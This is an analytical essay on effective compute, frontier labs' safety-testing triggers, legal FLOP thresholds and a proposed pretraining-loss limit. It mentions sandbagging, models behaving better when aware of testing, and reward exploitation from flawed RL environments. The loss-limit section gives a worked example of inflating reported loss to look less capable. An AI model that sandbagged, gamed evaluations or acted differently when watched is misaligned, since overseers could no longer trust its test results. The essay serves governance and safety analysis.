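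Forecasts of how long a cap on training compute would hold back AI also change. Forethought cites a proposed international agreement to limit training runs to 10²⁴ FLOP, and assumes that the compute needed for a given ability falls 3-fold a year. After five years, a model trained at the cap would have 243 times as much effective compute as one trained there at the start. If efficiency on fixed compute doubles only every 13 months, the figure is about 25, and the cap would hold back AI for much longer. It would lose its effect sooner than that if companies elsewhere kept scaling up and discovered algorithms that also work below the cap.

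Without a single measure of effective compute, the hardest claim to defend is that a software intelligence explosion will or won't happen because r is above or below 1. Across plausible choices of what to count as progress and as research input, r ranges from about 0.4 to above 2, and Tadepalli's version requires two such numbers to exceed the threshold together. An explosion remains possible, but forecasters can't yet use estimates of effective compute to determine whether to expect one.

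## How have safety rules used effective compute, and what did it miss?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all used growth in effective compute to decide when to test their models for dangerous abilities. The measure suited pretraining, but it could miss gains from post-training or a large improvement in a single skill. Anthropic and OpenAI have since replaced their numerical triggers with broader judgments about what a model can do. The main laws with compute thresholds use raw training compute rather than effective compute. Raw compute is easier to check but doesn't account for efficiency.

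### Twofold, fourfold and sixfold triggers

Anthropic (2023) set the earliest of these triggers in version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary plan for strengthening safeguards as models become more capable. The company promised to test for dangerous abilities, such as giving substantial help with a biological weapon, each time effective compute rose fourfold, even during a training run. It also promised to test every three months to catch improvements from fine-tuning and tools.

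Anthropic combined the fourfold interval with a safety margin. It designed its tests to give a warning before a model became dangerous, and aimed for a gap equivalent to a sixfold rise in effective compute. A model that fell just short of setting off the warning could have almost four times as much effective compute by the next test, leaving a factor of only 1.5 before the danger level. Many of the cheap enhancements that Davidson and colleagues studied were worth more than a factor of 5. Anthropic allowed for some of this by treating a model as dangerous if post-training that cost less than 1% of its total training cost would make it dangerous.

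OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) called for tests whenever effective compute more than doubled, or after a "major algorithmic breakthrough". It didn't define effective compute or set a testing timetable for post-training, though OpenAI promised to test as often as necessary to catch any non-trivial change. OpenAI expected some changes to come from outside training, as in an example scenario where staff discover a much better prompting technique and new projections put the risk from cyberattacks at the highest level within six months.

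Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, set a goal of testing at every sixfold rise in effective compute and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning.

The faster effective compute grows, the more often these triggers would go off. Anthropic later estimated that the compute in frontier training runs was growing 4.2-fold a year and that better algorithms contributed a further 2.8-fold, so effective compute was growing about 12-fold a year before counting gains from post-training.

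| Company and date | Rise in effective compute that requires new tests | Time limit for post-training | Time to reach the trigger at 12-fold growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | More than 2-fold | None | About 3 months |
| Anthropic, 2023 | 4-fold | 3 months | About 7 months |
| Google DeepMind, 2024 | 6-fold | 3 months | About 9 months |

At that rate, the time limits at Anthropic and Google DeepMind would usually have run out well before effective compute reached the trigger.

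### Loss for pretraining, a calendar for the rest

Anthropic defined effective compute in 2023 as roughly the compute a model would have needed without any improvements to pretraining or fine-tuning techniques. This definition includes fine-tuning, but Anthropic's example of how to track effective compute was loss on a test set, which misses most gains from post-training. If Anthropic relied on loss, the three-month limit was the only part of the schedule that dealt with post-training.

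Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) extended the limit to six months. The company said the shorter interval had forced teams to put frequent testing ahead of thorough testing and improving their methods. It also dropped the sixfold margin, because the science of evaluation wasn't mature enough to support a precise figure.

The definition in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) was more closely tied to the dangers being tested for. A fourfold rise in effective compute now meant that a pretrained model had improved on relevant tasks as much as it would have with four times the baseline model's training compute. Anthropic planned to measure this on a weighted mixture of datasets in areas such as coding and science. But it had no metric for progress in post-training, so it still measured that by elapsed time. In a footnote, Anthropic called effective compute a fairly new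 concept that it might replace.

A six-month limit on the time between tests stays the same however fast models improve. Anthropic's informal estimate was that post-training added a factor of 3 a year, or about 1.7 in six months. Epoch AI's central estimate for the introduction of reasoning training was a factor of 10, which would take more than two years at the average rate Anthropic estimated. A six-month limit would still trigger a test after a jump like that, but possibly months late.

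The same informal estimate affected one of the policy's most serious thresholds, a dramatic acceleration of AI progress. Anthropic multiplied three annual growth rates, 4.2, 2.8 and the estimate of 3 for post-training, and concluded that effective compute normally grows about 35-fold a year. It set the threshold at two years of such progress in one year, or roughly 1,000-fold. If post-training had added a factor of 2 a year, the same calculation would give about 550-fold, and a factor of 5 would give about 3,500-fold.

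### Claude 3.5 Sonnet

In June 2024, Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet and reported that it fell below the fourfold trigger for the full set of tests. The company also reported that the model solved 64% of the problems on an internal coding test, compared with 38% for Claude 3 Opus, previously Anthropic's most capable model. In each problem, the model got an open-source codebase and a written request to fix a bug or add a feature.

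These two results are compatible. Converting the 26-point gain into effective compute requires knowing how quickly scores on this test rise with training compute. If tenfold more compute added 50 points, the gain would equal a 3.3-fold increase in effective compute, which is below the trigger. If tenfold more compute added 20 points, it would equal a 20-fold increase, which is above it. Even then, Anthropic could have been following its rule, because it had defined effective compute by a model's general progress, with loss as the example, and not by its score on one coding test.

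The case shows that a model could improve greatly at coding, a skill relevant to autonomous AI, without setting off the trigger. Coding ability matters for several of the dangers that Anthropic was worried about, so a gain of this size was a good reason to run the full tests regardless of how the model's loss had changed. Anthropic ran safety tests on Claude 3.5 Sonnet anyway and concluded that it didn't need stronger safeguards, so the case doesn't show that the model was dangerous.

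A second weakness appears if a company calculates effective compute by multiplying the operations it used by a fixed factor for better algorithms. The problem arises when developers train a small model on extra text to make it cheaper to run. Consider three models trained with the same algorithms:

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 billion | 2 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | Baseline |
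| B | 33 billion | 18 trillion | 3.6 × 10²⁴ | About the same as A |
| C | 300 billion | 6 trillion | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | Much better |

Suppose the company tests A, then tests B because the time limit has run out. C has only three times as much training compute as B, so a fourfold trigger based on the number of training operations would not require a test. But C has nine times as much as A, and B performs no better than A. Matching the models on performance would give A and B the same effective compute and put C well past the trigger. Anthropic's published definition fits this second method, which is better for a safety rule.

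A company could also guard against surprises by predicting a new model's scores on the most relevant tests before training it. If the model did much better than predicted, the company would run the full tests and reconsider its trigger. This would have been a useful check on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and nobody would have had to convert the coding score into compute.

### What replaced the triggers

OpenAI dropped its twofold rule in April 2025. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) applies to any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a dangerous level of ability that existing safeguards don't cover. That includes every frontier model OpenAI plans to release, as well as unexpectedly capable small updates and distilled models. It can also include an old model if OpenAI changes how people can use it, such as by letting customers fine-tune it. In unclear cases, a group of senior staff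 decides.

The list of changes doesn't mention the twofold rule, but OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* gives a likely reason. It says that advances in reasoning allowed the company to improve its models more often, "sometimes without major new training runs". A trigger that depends on a larger run is of little use in those cases. OpenAI therefore planned to rely more on automated tests that it could run often, with deeper investigations to check them.

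The second version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from February 2025, replaced the sixfold goal with a plan to test its most powerful models regularly. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) introduced a third version that September, which covers a wider range of risks and refines the process for assessing them.

Anthropic kept its fourfold trigger until it rewrote its policy in February 2026. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires the company to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, and a separate analysis when it releases a model that it judges "significantly more capable" than those it has already analyzed. For a model used only internally, the company must publish the analysis within 30 days of deciding that the model poses significantly greater risks from automated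 research or misaligned behavior.

Effective compute remains in Anthropic's July policy only as an illustration. One of the policy's thresholds is a doubling in the rate of AI progress that plausibly comes from automated research and seems likely to lead to even faster progress. A footnote explains that if progress normally meant a 9-fold "effective scaleup" each year, doubling the rate would mean roughly 81-fold. But the threshold refers to "aggregate capabilities", and Anthropic admits that the threshold has been difficult to turn into a workable test. METR's October study of Anthropic shows why, since its range of estimates was too wide to tell whether the rate had doubled.

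OpenAI also began revising its safety framework in August, after its Astra model came close to the highest threshold for cyberattacks, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model had reached that threshold. An overall figure for effective compute could not have shown this, because the finding was about one skill.

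Later that month, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company was still working on a framework for this and described full safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments about a system's risks, as a goal. Such a rule would apply directly to reinforcement learning, the stage of training that a trigger based on loss is most likely to miss.

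### Laws that count operations

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then test the model, assess and reduce its risks, and report serious incidents. A 2023 US executive order, revoked in January 2025, set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act also uses a 10²⁶ threshold. OpenAI (2026) published a separate governance framework in May to explain how its practices fit the Californian and European rules, and kept its Preparedness Framework as the foundation of those practices.

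A legal threshold in effective compute would give developers and regulators much more to argue about. The law would have to name a reference method, a test and a scaling curve, and much of the evidence would be the developer's secret data. Suppose a developer trains a model with 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP three years after the date of the reference method. A court would have to choose between two defensible estimates of the model's effective compute. If algorithms improve 1.6-fold a year, as Gundlach found for one small model, it is about 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is under the European threshold. At Ho and colleagues' rate of 2.7-fold a year, it is about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is well over.

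European legislators let the European Commission change the compute threshold as algorithms and hardware improve. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk on other grounds, such as benchmark results or the number of users. A developer whose model is above the threshold can argue that it poses no such risk. The law counts compute for fine-tuning and for generating synthetic data as well as for pretraining, which closes some loopholes.

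A fixed compute threshold weakens quickly as training methods improve. EU negotiators agreed on 10²⁵ FLOP in December 2023. If methods improve 2.7-fold a year, a result that took 10²⁵ FLOP then would take about 5 × 10²³ three years later. At Anson Ho's guess of 10-fold a year, it would take only 10²². How much this matters depends on the law's purpose. Help with a biological weapon is just as dangerous from a model trained with little compute, so a threshold meant to catch that ability has to fall as methods improve. If the aim is to watch the most advanced models, a fixed threshold becomes too low, because more and more ordinary models exceed it as training budgets grow.

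Post-training can make a model far more capable while leaving it just below the threshold. Suppose a developer pretrains a model with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and uses 5% more on reasoning training, which keeps the total under the threshold of 10²⁵. If the reasoning training improves the model as much as multiplying its pretraining compute by 9, as Epoch AI estimated for OpenAI's o1 on science questions, the model's effective compute on that kind of task is about 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

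A limit on training compute also does not count the compute people use after a model's release. In AISI's tests, a larger token budget let the best models complete much longer cybersecurity tasks, but their training compute, and therefore their legal status, stayed the same.

### Why a crude trigger can still be useful

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defend compute thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), but only as a first filter. They think a large training run is a good reason to examine a model more closely, and that the choice of safeguards should depend on what the examination finds. Compute can work as a first filter even if it is only fairly loosely related to danger. A threshold also spares most small developers this scrutiny, since they can't afford a training run large enough to cross it.

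Heim and Koessler also point out that a developer can calculate a model's training compute before training starts. For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training data, multiplying the two numbers together and then by six gives 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The EU can therefore require developers to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold. Scores on dangerous tasks, by contrast, are available only once there is a model to test, and by then someone may already have stolen or misused it.

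Training compute is also difficult to dispute, because it leaves evidence in chip records and cloud bills. Capability scores depend on how hard the testers try, which tools they give the model, and maybe even whether the model cooperates. OpenAI lists sandbagging, in which a model performs differently in safety tests than in real use, as a problem that could invalidate such tests, but sandbagging wouldn't change the number of operations used to train the model.

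These arguments are weaker for effective compute than for raw compute. Before training ends, a company can only estimate effective compute, by forecasting its model's loss from smaller runs. Outsiders would need the company's scaling curves to check the figure. Effective compute made more sense in a company's own policy than it would in law, because the company has the curves and doesn't need to convince a court. But outsiders couldn't easily tell whether a model reported as just under the trigger was really over it.

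### Missed models and needless tests

Raw compute and effective compute matched on loss go wrong in different situations:

| Situation | Trigger based on raw compute | Trigger based on loss |
|---|---|---|
| A better pretraining method makes a model far more capable with no extra compute | Misses it | Requires a test |
| Cheap reasoning training makes a model far more capable | Misses it | Misses it |
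| A developer trains a smaller model on much more text, with no gain in ability | Requires a needless test | Requires no test |
| A model improves only at predicting text that has nothing to do with any danger | Requires no test if compute is unchanged | Requires a needless test |

Missing a dangerous model is usually a worse error than running a needless test, because the public may be using the model before anybody notices the problem. This favors setting triggers low. But needless tests take time, and Anthropic found that its three-month schedule left teams less time for thorough work. Developers can reduce this burden by running a quick automated test first and investigating fully only if the result is worrying. Anthropic's 2024 policy and OpenAI's 2025 framework both worked roughly this way.

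Companies can also combine triggers and test a model if any one of them goes off. Suppose two triggers each miss 20% of dangerous models and each require tests for 30% of harmless ones. If their errors are independent, the pair misses only 4% of the dangerous models but requires tests for 51% of the harmless ones. The improvement is much smaller if both triggers fail for the same reason. Raw compute and loss can both miss the effects of reasoning training, so using them together does little to catch a model like o1. A time limit or an automated test of dangerous skills would be a better second trigger, because neither depends on how the model was improved.

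## Would a limit on prediction loss work better?

A limit on prediction loss would be easier to apply than a limit on effective compute, because an assessor with access to a model can measure its loss directly. But developers could still make models more capable through reinforcement learning, and they could artificially raise the models' loss to stay within the limit.

### Pachocki's proposal

In November 2026, Pachocki proposed that AI developers commit to common limits based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behavior had reached a concrete milestone. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, which looks for signs of misbehavior in the reasoning a model writes before it answers. An industry standard would set the first limit and its milestone, and further limits would follow.

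Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that developers would also agree on common ways to test models and check one another's safety claims. Pachocki didn't say where the first limit should be or when it should start.

A limit on prediction loss might have to start soon, which would leave little time to negotiate it. Pachocki expects models with a loss of about 0.68 to 0.7 to be more capable, harder to audit and more aware of being tested. An unreleased OpenAI model had reached 0.732 in November, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report. If OpenAI's loss keeps falling by 0.156 a year, the rate that Cotra, Denain and Cunningham found after February 2026, it will reach 0.7 about two and a half months after that model and 0.68 about four months after it, though the trend could change.

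机器之心 also summarizes Pachocki's reasons for choosing loss. Loss reflects a broad range of abilities in one number, and it doesn't reach a ceiling as quickly as ordinary benchmarks. It might give warning of abilities that nobody is testing for yet. Developers can also measure it before reinforcement learning begins, which matters if that stage is risky.

### A limit without a multiplier

Loss reflects compute, algorithms and data together because improving any of them lowers it. A developer might reduce loss from 0.76 to 0.70 with a larger training run, a better architecture or more useful text. A loss limit treats all three the same, so nobody has to work out how much each contributed.

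Mathematically, a limit on loss is a limit on loss-matched effective compute without the conversion. Lower loss always means more compute on the reference method's curve, so

L_new < L_limit exactly when C_loss > C_limit

C_limit is the compute at which the reference method would reach the limit. An assessor can check the left side just by scoring the new model on a text. Checking the right side also requires the curve's floor and exponent, which outsiders don't know and developers can only estimate.

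Converting loss to effective compute still matters when deciding how far apart to set successive limits. With the earlier illustrative exponent of 0.1, a fall in loss from 0.70 to 0.68 represents a 1.7-fold rise in effective compute if the floor is 0.3, but a 9-fold rise if the floor is 0.6. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) reports that Pachocki concedes four weaknesses: the floor is unknown, loss misses advances outside pretraining, it isn't tied to tests developers can act on, and comparing laboratories is difficult.

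Comparing losses directly between laboratories would be misleading because the published figures were measured on different code. Claude 1, from March 2023, had a loss of 0.313 on Anthropic's code, while OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, a far more capable model released more than three years later, had a loss of 0.761 on OpenAI's code. A common ban on models with a loss below 0.7, applied to these figures without adjustment, would have covered Claude 1 but not GPT-6.2 Astra.

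This problem looks solvable. Larsen and colleagues at the AI Futures Project think a third party could fairly easily create a shared dataset for all the leading developers, and scoring loss per character would remove the effect of different tokenizers. Don't Worry About the Vase argues that comparisons between companies aren't necessary at first, because the most important information is how loss changes within one company's models. Each company could then have a limit on its own scale, though the companies would have to agree on which limits were equally strict.

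### Kaplan's objections

Kaplan replied for Anthropic in December. He welcomed the proposal and published his company's loss figures, but argued that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

One problem with a limit on prediction loss is that it misses gains from reinforcement learning. A limit set between the losses of GPT-4.5 and o3 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, although o3 was more capable. Anthropic's recent figures show a milder case. Claude Opus 5.5 had a loss of 0.243 and scored 177.4 on the AECI, the company's capability index, while an internal model from August had a loss of 0.238 and scored 175.8. A limit of 0.24 on Anthropic's scale would have stopped the internal model and allowed Opus 5.5, although Opus 5.5 scored slightly higher.

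A limit on prediction loss would leave developers free to expand reinforcement learning after pretraining. Lambert (2026), in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, says that reinforcement learning now uses more compute than pretraining on balance. One of his examples is Beam, a model pretrained on 6,144 chips for just under four weeks. Its reinforcement learning then used about 10,500 chips of the same type for four weeks, or at least 1.7 times as much chip time.

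#### Making loss look worse

Kaplan also objects that developers could easily raise their loss without making the finished model less useful. According to 机器之心, his examples include changing how the learning rate falls at the end of training, adding other training objectives, and leaving the training data in a different format from the test text. Developers could do any of these without meaning to cheat, because a limit would give them little reason to choose the option with the lowest loss.

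Customers don't pay for low pretraining loss, so a company can raise it with almost no harm to its business. To look worse on a capability index, a company would have to sell a worse product or misreport its results, and auditors would be more likely to catch the misreporting.

Like Ivanov, Larsen and colleagues use the extreme case of a highly capable model that never writes the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite, so a rule setting a minimum prediction loss would allow it, however high the minimum was set.

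An auditor would notice an infinite score, but a developer could raise the loss substantially with a much less obvious change. Suppose a model has a loss of 0.70. Its developer picks 1% of tokens that the model gives a probability of one half, and trains it to give them a probability of one in a million. This adds 0.01 × ln(500,000), or about 0.13, to the average loss. The reported loss is now 0.83, which makes the model look well behind GPT-6.2 Astra on the same scale, even though it predicts the other 99% of tokens as well as before.

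Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors read the pretraining code and datasets to catch such changes. Auditors could also train the model a little further to bring out abilities the developer had hidden. But it won't always be clear what counts as gaming. If a company starts training its models to predict several tokens at once, that could be a way around the limit or just a better method.

Critics disagree about how serious this weakness is. In the comments on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman argues that it is surely easy to raise perplexity while barely harming the abilities a company cares about. Davidmanheim replies that most other plausible measures would be easier to game, though he agrees that a company could readily sabotage its score on a particular dataset. Kaplan's point about customers seems to favor capability indexes here, at least for models that a company intends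 to sell rather than keep for internal research.

#### More reinforcement learning

Finally, Kaplan objects that a limit on loss could make models less safe. Developers who couldn't improve pretraining would probably take smaller, cheaper base models and train them with very intensive reinforcement learning. They might also move some ordinary next-token prediction into that later stage, where the limit wouldn't apply.

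Anthropic trains its models on thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, which are tasks with automatic scoring. If an environment's scoring is flawed, intensive training can teach a model to exploit the flaw and to pursue high scores in general. Kaplan links some recent alignment incidents to faulty environments. By contrast, he thinks stronger base models learn more general lessons from alignment training.

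His evidence includes an automated audit of four models that went through post-training at about the same time. Lower scores mean less misaligned behavior:

| Model, from weakest to strongest base model | Misalignment score |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 3.10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.79 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2.67 |

Kaplan calls this preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 was also the most aware of being tested and might have behaved better for that reason. The comparison doesn't vary the amount of reinforcement learning, so it can't show that more reinforcement learning makes a model worse.

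Letting loss keep falling also carries a risk. OpenAI found that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less for a monitor to read. Kaplan accepts this, but expects monitoring models to improve along with the models they monitor. He concludes that limiting only pretraining would be more dangerous than letting loss fall. This is plausible, but it depends on monitors keeping up, and Pachocki proposed the limit because he doubts that current monitoring will.

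### What Kaplan would add

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and track several other things alongside it:

- the capability of finished models, using an index such as the ECI;
- their ability to evade monitoring, using tests designed for that purpose;
- how much AI speeds up AI research, and how far people remain involved in it.

He also supports embedded evaluators, outside assessors with access similar to an employee's, who could test a company's strongest models before release. Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to having them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested a cooling-off period, in which a company would wait some days after training a new frontier model before using it for research into more capable AI. Evaluators could test the model during that time.

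Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) similarly argues that progress in monitoring and the share of development work done by AI deserve at least as much attention as the usual performance measures.

### Unused progress under a limit

Larsen and colleagues analyzed a simple version of the proposal, in which developers train no models with lower perplexity for at least the next few months. Besides gaming, they worry most that researchers would keep discovering better algorithms that their companies couldn't fully use. Suppose that during a year-long limit, better methods cut the compute needed for a given loss by a factor of 2.7, and companies acquire enough chips for training runs four times as large. When the limit ends, a company could increase effective compute almost 11-fold in its next run.

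Somebody could also leak or steal the unused methods, which would help any developer that hadn't accepted the limit. Stein-Perlman thinks theft by China would probably end the slowdown suddenly. He would rather cap compute or delay the use of new models, and he wants any agreement to restrict AI research as well as training runs.

Larsen and colleagues point out that almost every way of slowing AI has a version of this problem. If companies move chips from AI research to other work, they can move them back. If they delay using new models, more capable ones accumulate in the meantime. The build-up under a loss limit would be somewhat smaller than under a limit on all capabilities, because companies could still use their advances in post-training.

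That same freedom might make the limit ineffective. Larsen and colleagues think today's base models may already be good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher fairly efficiently. Such a system could then probably develop still more capable AI without breaking the limit on pretraining loss.

Larsen and colleagues favor the proposal anyway, because an incomplete limit can still delay progress. If a burst of progress followed, the limit would be harmful only if the burst did more damage than the delay had prevented, and companies could avoid a burst by lifting the limit gradually. Larsen and colleagues expect auditors to notice flagrant gaming, and companies could then amend the standard. They also think a first agreement would make it easier to add limits on post-training. The proposal could backfire if it displaced a better one, but they think it is more likely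 to help by providing a real standard to build on.

A loss limit could slow progress substantially even if work outside pretraining continued. Ivanov infers from his estimate for open-weight models that it could at most halve the pace of progress. He isn't sure that this would hold for the leading closed models, particularly if companies shifted their effort to post-training.

### Comparing four kinds of limit

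| Limit on | What outsiders could verify | What could still grow | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw training compute | Operations, from chip records and cloud bills | Gains from better algorithms and data; inference compute | A regulator, with help from cloud companies |
| Effective compute | Operations, but not the multiplier without the developer's scaling curves | Abilities that the chosen yardstick misses | Mainly the developer |
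| Prediction loss | Loss on a shared text, if they have access to the base model | Reinforcement learning, scaffolding and inference compute | A third party with technical auditors |
| Tested capability | Scores of finished models | Abilities that the tests miss | Embedded evaluators |

A limit on raw compute is the easiest to verify, but the usual threshold may no longer restrict the best models. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, disclosed in December that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, often far less. Some of these models advanced the frontier. Kaplan thinks a company might be able to stay at the frontier without exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP in any single training run. Since June, Anthropic has called for lowering the legal threshold to 10²⁵ FLOP. A threshold of 10²⁵ would cover more models but would need lowering again as methods improved.

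A limit on effective compute adds little to a limit on loss or capability. It amounts to one or the other, depending on whether the assessor matches models on loss or on tasks, but it also requires an uncertain conversion to effective compute.

A capability limit covers reinforcement learning and is harder to evade with a product that has to attract customers. But evaluators can apply it only after a company has created the model, and the result depends on how they run the tests. For example, Anthropic's published AECI scores compare Claude models in their best internal configurations with OpenAI models in their public ones. Loss can be measured earlier, so the two limits would work well together. A company that reached the loss limit would stop before the next stage of training, and one that stayed under it would still have to pass the capability tests.

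Both kinds of limit would need a trusted outsider to judge compliance. Larsen and colleagues support a loss limit only if a reasonable third party does this, and they note that Pachocki didn't name one. METR's study of Anthropic is a partial precedent. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether the findings depended on the missing evidence. A judge of a loss limit would need similar access to training code and data, but could publish whether the model was over the limit without revealing how the company had trained it.
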